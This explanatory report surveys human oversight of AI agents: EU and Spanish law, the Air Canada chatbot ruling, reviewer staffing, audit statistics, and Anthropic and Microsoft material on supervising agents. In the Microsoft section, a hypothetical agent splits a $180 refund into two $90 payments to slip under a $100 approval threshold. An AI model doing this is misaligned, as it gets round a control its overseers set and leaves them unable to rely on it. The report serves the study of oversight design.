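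A high-risk system on the market before the rules start applying to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, thinks the exemption encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early.

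How much this exemption matters for assistants depends on what counts as a significant change. A hiring program from 2027 might run unchanged for ten years, but companies often replace the language model behind an assistant within months. If authorities treat a new model as a significant change, few assistants will remain exempt for long. If they don't, a company could keep an old exemption for what is really a new product.

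### When data protection law gives a right to a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

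The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect. Being underpaid by $27 probably isn't significant enough. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, adds that EU rules on consumer credit and on financial services sold at a distance contain their own rights to human intervention.

European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

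Courts have also examined how much of a role people actually play in a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the closures, but it hadn't shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

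### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain's Customer Service Act, Act 10/2025, covers small problems as well as serious ones, and firms must comply from 27 December 2026. According to Clifford Chance's *Legal bites on consumer protection in Spain (I)* (2026), the Act applies to two groups of firms. The first is firms of any size that provide basic services, including water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and finance. The second is other businesses that sell mainly to consumers in Spain and that, counting the rest of their corporate group, have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million.

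These firms can't use answering machines or similar devices as their only customer service. A customer who asks for a person must get one by telephone, within three minutes on average in at least 95% of cases. A customer who is unhappy with that person's service can ask for a supervisor.

| What the customer raises | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An interruption to an essential service | 2 hours |
| An incorrect charge | 5 days |
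| Most other complaints | 15 business days |

If the imaginary shop were large and sold to customers in Spain, it would have five days to respond to a complaint about the restocking fee.

The Act allows a clumsy handover. It gives customers a right to speak to a person by telephone, so a firm might respond to a customer stuck in a chat by displaying a phone number. Unless the firm also passes on the conversation, the customer will have to start again.

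Firms must also assess the quality of their service every year, or every two years if they aren't large. An accredited auditor must check the measurements, and firms must publish both the assessment and the auditor's report. These requirements make it harder for a firm to appear compliant while customers wait half an hour.

### Proposals in the EU and the United States

EU law doesn't let customers insist on dealing with a person in every kind of dispute. But traders must already give customers a way to contact them quickly and effectively, and Inside Privacy concludes that a chatbot can't be the only channel.

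On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would include a right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Companies could still use chatbots but would have to let existing customers who couldn't solve their problem reach staff, The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree and have set no timetable.

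The proposal also covers AI agents that make purchases. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), a business would have to ask each consumer, at first use, whether they want to confirm every contract, accept the agent's choices, or confirm only some types of contract, such as those above a maximum price. The consumer could change this choice later. A price limit would reduce the fatigue that approval prompts cause, but many people may choose to confirm everything and then stop reading the prompts, as users of coding agents do.

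Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 578 has required food delivery platforms to provide a human representative when their automated systems can't resolve a customer's problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.

A federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, would go much further. It would require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a human on request. Customers who reach an agent overseas could also ask for one in the United States, so the bill is partly a measure to protect American jobs. Members introduced versions in both the Senate and the House, and it was still a proposal when Contact Center Pipeline described it in 2026. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member would have to reintroduce it.

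### Air Canada and its chatbot

A customer who reaches a person may still not get a remedy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

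Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on its answer.

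Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the idea remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse the company, because a customer has no reason to know that one page is more reliable than another.

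The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada had provided little evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence against a negligence claim. But companies are still likely to be held responsible in many similar cases. In the EU, too, traders are responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers, according to Inside Privacy. If the shop's assistant promises a full refund, the customer can claim against the shop, whichever AI company supplied the model. Whether the shop can recover the money from that company depends largely on their contract.

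### When the nearest person takes the blame

The company may have to pay while someone else takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame despite having little control, which protects the technology and its makers.

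Elish drew partly on two disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a misleading indicator light led operators to think an open valve had closed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts of both disasters focused on human error, although the design of the automation had limited what the operators and pilots knew or had practised.

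A more recent case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and having no adequate way to deal with their growing complacency. Vasquez did have control and failed to use it, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly.

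Approval prompts could easily produce the same pattern. A log showing that a programmer approved the deletion of a database is simple evidence against the programmer. An investigator may never ask whether anyone could have caught the mistake unless the log also records that the prompt was the programmer's 180th that day and showed only a line of code.

### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

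In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight may then do harm by making a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, without addressing whether it should use the algorithm at all.

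Article 14 partly addresses these objections. It makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, so a system that nobody could reasonably monitor or stop would be the provider's failure before it was the supervisor's. The law also sets separate requirements for accuracy, risk management and record keeping. A company can't avoid these by adding a supervisor, because doing so doesn't change the system's classification.

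There is also a practical case for such duties. Some failures are easy to notice because the customer is already complaining. When Taobao's workers took over after a technical problem, the chats took longer but ended about as well as those workers had handled alone. A person can also consider facts that the system couldn't record. Without a duty, a company has less reason to pay for anyone with the authority to do this, and removing the duty wouldn't make the system more accurate.

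This reply is more convincing for rights to reach a person than for constant monitoring. Green's objection still applies wherever a regulator accepts the presence of a supervisor as proof that supervision works.

### What evidence could a regulator demand?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. A checklist is cheap, but a company can tick every item even if its supervisors catch no bad outputs. An experiment measures whether supervisors notice bad outputs and override them correctly, but it requires expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace. They suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the checklist results are unclear.

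The table shows what each approach might look like for Article 14. The items in the middle column follow their examples.

| Requirement | Checklist | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | supervisors have had training | they can predict which cases it will get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | supervisors have read a warning | they catch nearly as many errors with its advice on screen as without it |
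| Override the output | they have permission to do so | they overrule planted errors and leave correct outputs alone |
| Stop the system | there is a stop button | in a surprise drill, they halt it in time and without damage |

A regulator would need to see how often human reviewers overrule correct recommendations, as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Its loan officers overrule 80% of the wrong ones, but also 10% of the right ones. They correct 40 errors and introduce 95, so the bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions instead of 50. If they correct 40 errors, the officers reduce the total only if they overrule fewer than about 4% of the correct recommendations (40 out of 950). They might still be worth having if the errors they correct are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

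A regulator can therefore learn very little from the number of overrides alone. It could also ask how long supervisors spend on each case, how many cases they handle in a shift, and whether anyone has been penalised for stopping the system. It could require a new test after a major change to the model or the staff. To keep the results reliable, it could follow Spain's customer-service rules, which require an outside auditor to check each firm's measurements and the firm to publish the auditor's report.

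Small firms may struggle to afford such experiments, so providers could run the basic ones and deployers could check a sample of their own cases. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using it and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before the agency began.

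## Which work should go to people and which to automation?

Supervision that works in a test must also be feasible with the staff available. Suppose the imaginary shop grows to 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000 actions an hour. If people review a tenth of them at two minutes each, reviewing takes 200 minutes every hour, which is more than three people working without a break. If the agents run day and night, the shop needs about 14 full-time reviewers, because a week has 168 hours and an employee works roughly 40 of them.

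Reviewing every action would take ten times as many people, or about two for every three agents. Much of the labour the agents saved would then go into checking them.

### What review costs

According to *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide by the management consultancy McKinsey, human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service for a bank. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for 20–25%. McKinsey doesn't explain how it reached these estimates, which exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

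If the shares are about right, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by about 11%, while halving the time people spend on reviews would cut those costs by about 36%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to reduce the number of cases that need a person and to simplify each review.

Two minutes per review may be optimistic for a bank. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that signs up 2,500 more customers a year costs about $5,000 more to run, or $2 per customer. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10–20% of such cases. If oversight is 70% of the $2, each review costs $7–14, enough for 7 to 14 minutes of work by someone paid $60 an hour. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for two kinds of banking agent. Agents can still save money. In another example, the cost of opening an account falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing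 the work.

Banks may soon have one employee supervising 20 to 30 agents, according to a McKinsey report summarised by CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers. At the shop's pace, 25 agents would take 500 actions an hour. A supervisor who spent the whole hour on two-minute reviews could check 30 of those actions, or 6%, so the choice of which actions to review matters a great deal.

### Five ways to use reviewers

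People can review an agent's work at several points. The table assumes that each of the 50 agents completes one task an hour, and that each task has a plan, 20 actions and a finished result. The review times and the shares of actions reviewed are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

| What people review | Reviews per hour | Minutes each | People needed | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
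|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 2 | 33 | a single harmful step, before it happens | almost anything, once reviewers get tired |
| Every plan | 50 | 4 | 3.3 | misunderstood requests and bad approaches | actions that depart from the plan |
| Exceptions (3% of actions) | 30 | 4 | 2 | risks that somebody foresaw | wrong actions that look normal |
| Random audits (1% of actions) | 10 | 6 | 1 | common faults, including unforeseen ones | about 99% of individual errors |
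| All finished work | 50 | 10 | 8.3 | faults in the result | damage done along the way |

Suppose 1% of the actions, or ten an hour, are wrong. If the 33 people who review every action refuse errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, who refused about 14% of dangerous commands, they will stop one or two errors an hour. Now suppose a program flags eight of the ten errors as exceptions. In Yan's study, people who saw only the actions a program had passed to them refused 54% of those that overreached. At that rate, two people reviewing exceptions would stop about four errors an hour.

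The comparison depends heavily on how attentive the 33 people are. The volunteers in Yan's study who had to approve or refuse every action refused 60% of the overreach. If the shop's staff kept up that rate all day, they would stop six errors an hour. That is more than the two people reviewing exceptions would stop, but it takes over 16 times as many staff.

Reviewing a coding agent's plans seems a good use of people's time, because developers most often step in when an agent has misunderstood the task. It also matches how people already divide the work with agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

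Reviewing finished work is most useful when staff can test the result before anyone relies on it, as they can with code. Reviewing an email can't prevent harm if the customer has already read it.

The five arrangements also work well together. For example, the shop could review exceptions as they come up and use random audits to find what its flagging program misses.

### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

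Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should review actions according to their risk. Pan's criteria are the effect on the customer, the value at stake, whether the action is reversible, and how uncertain the case is. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not.

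For the shop, stakes and reversibility give four groups:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Labelling a message: let it run and audit a sample | Telling a customer when a parcel will arrive: check it automatically and audit a sample |
| **A lot at stake** | Changing the price of every product: approve the plan, try it on a few products, keep the old prices | Paying a supplier $50,000: have a person approve each payment |

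Actions in the bottom right group may be rare enough for people to examine properly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, the shop's agents would take eight irreversible actions an hour, and one person could spend five minutes on each and have 20 minutes left.

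The shop's own share of irreversible actions would probably be much higher. Almost half of the sampled actions came from software engineering, while a customer-service agent sends messages all day, and nobody can take back a message that a customer has read. An AI model classified the sampled actions, and it couldn't tell whether some were real or only tests. With so many messages going out, the shop can't have people approve every irreversible action, so it also has to consider how much harm each one could do.

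An organisation can make some actions easier to undo. If its payment software waits an hour before sending money, a supervisor who spots a mistake can cancel the payment in that time. If deleted records stay in a recoverable folder for 30 days, staff can restore them. People can then review these actions afterwards instead of having to approve them in advance.

Small losses can also add up, since an agent that overpays every refund by $2 may do so thousands of times before anyone notices. A daily cap on total refunds limits the damage whatever the cause, because an agent that reaches the cap has to stop, even if each refund looked fine individually.

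### What an audit can prove

In a random audit, someone checks a sample of actions chosen by chance. If a proportion p of all actions are wrong, the chance that n sampled actions are all correct is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 sampled actions are correct, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its actions are wrong. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of actions sampled.

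| Samples, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Reviewing time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one full-time employee about a year and a half. But even a 1% error rate isn't very reassuring, since at the shop's scale it means ten wrong actions an hour.

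If one of the 300 actions is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the shop would need to check about 475 actions, and find no second error, to bring it back to 1%. A good agent will often fail a strict test. If 0.2% of its actions are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 45% of the time.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them could find nothing wrong in 300 samples when the true rate was close to 2%. The actions also have to come from many separate conversations, because an agent that misunderstands one customer may repeat the same mistake for the next ten steps. The result applies only to the agent at the time of the audit, so a new model or a rewritten policy requires a new sample.

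Some of the most important actions may hardly appear in a random sample. If 20 of the 1,000 actions each hour are large payments, an audit of 1% will include about one large payment every five hours. The shop should sample those payments much more often. But if it makes only 5,000 of them a year, it can't collect 30,000 to audit. Sampling can't show that disastrous errors are extremely rare in actions the shop seldom takes, so the shop needs spending limits and approval for those actions.

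### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study also examined how users supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted Claude more. The study defines a turn as the time from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

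That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

The study doesn't show how many mistakes the interruptions caught. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

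Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. These questions mean the user doesn't have to notice every uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

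Close supervision gets harder as tasks get longer and more complex. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. Among agents built by other companies, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't.

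People can intervene less without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better model could explain both changes.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and usage data can't show whether users who stopped approving actions were any safer. Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, is better evidence for the conclusion.

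### The time people spend managing agents

Anthropic's employees now have more agents than they can easily attend to. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, describes a study of its workforce that the company published in October 2026. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Setting up, directing and supervising AI, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

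Neither percentage measures how people spend their working hours. An employee may have several agents waiting while busy with another, and an idle agent costs little. The 22% is a share of sessions, which may be long or short. A more direct sign of the burden is that staff in non-technical jobs would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce, though presumably most of them don't read it all.

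By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the company assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of all agents and the helper agents they started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An average employee therefore had about 240 agent hours a week to supervise, though the agents didn't necessarily do six times as much useful work.

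*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mostly the tedious parts. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the company isn't typical, since it builds its own agents and encourages staff to use them. Other businesses may take longer to reach that share, or may choose a lower one.

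Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of this, but the increase was 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. People may be using some of the time they save on execution to decide what the agents should do.

### The case for keeping close control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users hand more control to an agent. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. They want people to have reliable ways to override any agent that developers build, but they don't ask for a person to approve every action.

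Their argument gives some support to people who want to follow each step, because actions that seem safe individually can combine to cause harm. For example, an agent might open a list of customers, copy it into a new document, then share the document with an outside supplier. Someone who saw only the last step might not know that the document contained private data.

Approving each step makes most sense for a short series of dangerous actions. An engineer moving a live database to a new server may have ten commands to approve, and may understand all of them but be unable to reverse the last few. The engineer can realistically read ten commands carefully, and the harm from an unnoticed mistake could far outweigh the time spent reading.

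Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for human control of decisions about nuclear weapons. But the people involved were investigating one extraordinary alarm and had independent evidence, so the incident supports having experts review exceptions more than having people approve routine actions.

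It isn't clear which of today's products the proposal would rule out. Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale classes any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which seems to include ordinary coding agents. Their written definition covers only agents that can do this beyond predefined constraints, so a coding agent confined to a sandbox might be acceptable.

### The case for limits and exceptions

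Many businesses would rather have people set limits on what an agent may do and handle the cases that fall outside them. People can then spend ten minutes on a difficult refund or a suspected fraud, where their attention is most likely to change the outcome, instead of glancing at hundreds of routine actions.

The arrangement depends on somebody setting good limits and keeping them up to date. Pan notes that people change the policies governing agents much more slowly than the agents act. Pan asked an executive at an international bank whether the bank could adjust an agent's permissions immediately when circumstances changed, and the executive admitted that this was hard and needed further study. If fraudsters discover that the shop never reviews refunds below $100, for instance, they can make many $99 claims before anyone changes the limit.

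Pan wants banks to collect evidence on which checkpoints catch serious problems and which only cause delay. A bank might still keep a checkpoint that rarely stops anything, because the bank needs a named person to be accountable for the decision. But it should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

### The case for automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can check all 1,000 actions an hour and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. When people can't keep up, the alternative may be that nobody checks most actions, which is a strong reason to let software do most of the routine checking.

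The reviewer should be reasonably independent of the agent. An agent that has spent a long time producing an answer may not judge it well, because its context includes its own earlier assumptions. A session at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, therefore recommended giving the check a separate context. This should help with mistakes that come from the agent's working notes, but it is less likely to help if the agent and the reviewer run on the same model and misunderstand the refund policy in the same way.

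People can look for such shared mistakes by auditing a random sample of the actions the reviewer approved. The audit will probably find a mistake that affects 2% of refunds but miss one that affects one refund in 100,000, so automated review still needs firm limits on what the agent can do.

### Microsoft's draft rules

However a company divides checking between people and automation, its agents will sometimes be unable to finish a task without bypassing a human control. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, puts human control first. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model must fail a task if completing it would break a rule in the code. The model must also accept correction and shutdown, and must not expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from the people reviewing it.

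Suppose the shop's approval software breaks down while a $180 refund is waiting. An agent whose only goal was to finish the task might split the refund into two $90 payments, each below the $100 threshold. An agent following a rule like Microsoft's would leave the refund unpaid and report the problem. The customer would have to wait, but the shop could still rely on its threshold.

The draft requires an agent to respect whatever controls people have chosen. It doesn't specify how many actions people should approve, and it is compatible with all the arrangements above. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Reuters that the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Microsoft will have to test whether the trained models follow it reliably.

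### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better measurements would settle or narrow some of these disputes. Researchers don't yet know how many errors people and automated reviewers catch in ordinary work, how often both miss the same ones, or whether experienced users interrupt agents in time to prevent harm. They also don't know how often a series of actions that each look harmless ends badly. Companies could investigate these questions with planted errors, random audits and trials that randomly assign users to different kinds of supervision.

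A good way to tell whether someone's objection to automation is factual is to ask what they would want if automation proved more accurate. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 4% of applicants, while its automated system wrongly refuses 2%. Someone who preferred officers because they seemed more accurate should now prefer the system. But another person may still want an officer to decide, because they think whoever refuses a loan should have to listen to the applicant and answer for the decision. More accuracy measurements wouldn't change that view, though they would show how many more applicants would be wrongly refused if officers decided.

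Companies and customers can also agree on the facts and still want different things. If the shop cuts its reviews in half, it saves wages, but some of the customers it underpays will never notice. Microsoft's rule reflects a similar choice, to accept more unfinished tasks in return for more dependable human control. How many unfinished tasks are worth accepting depends partly on what people think control is for. Someone who values control only for preventing harm would give it up once an agent was safe enough, but Mitchell and colleagues think people should always keep some.

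Very rare disasters are harder to classify. An agent system that took 1,000 actions an hour without stopping, with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per action, would have a disaster about every six weeks. Auditors would need about three million clean samples to show by sampling that the chance was lower than that. The size of the risk is a question of fact, but a company will usually have to act before anyone can answer it. People then have to decide whether the company must prove that removing a human check is safe or its critics must prove that it is dangerous.
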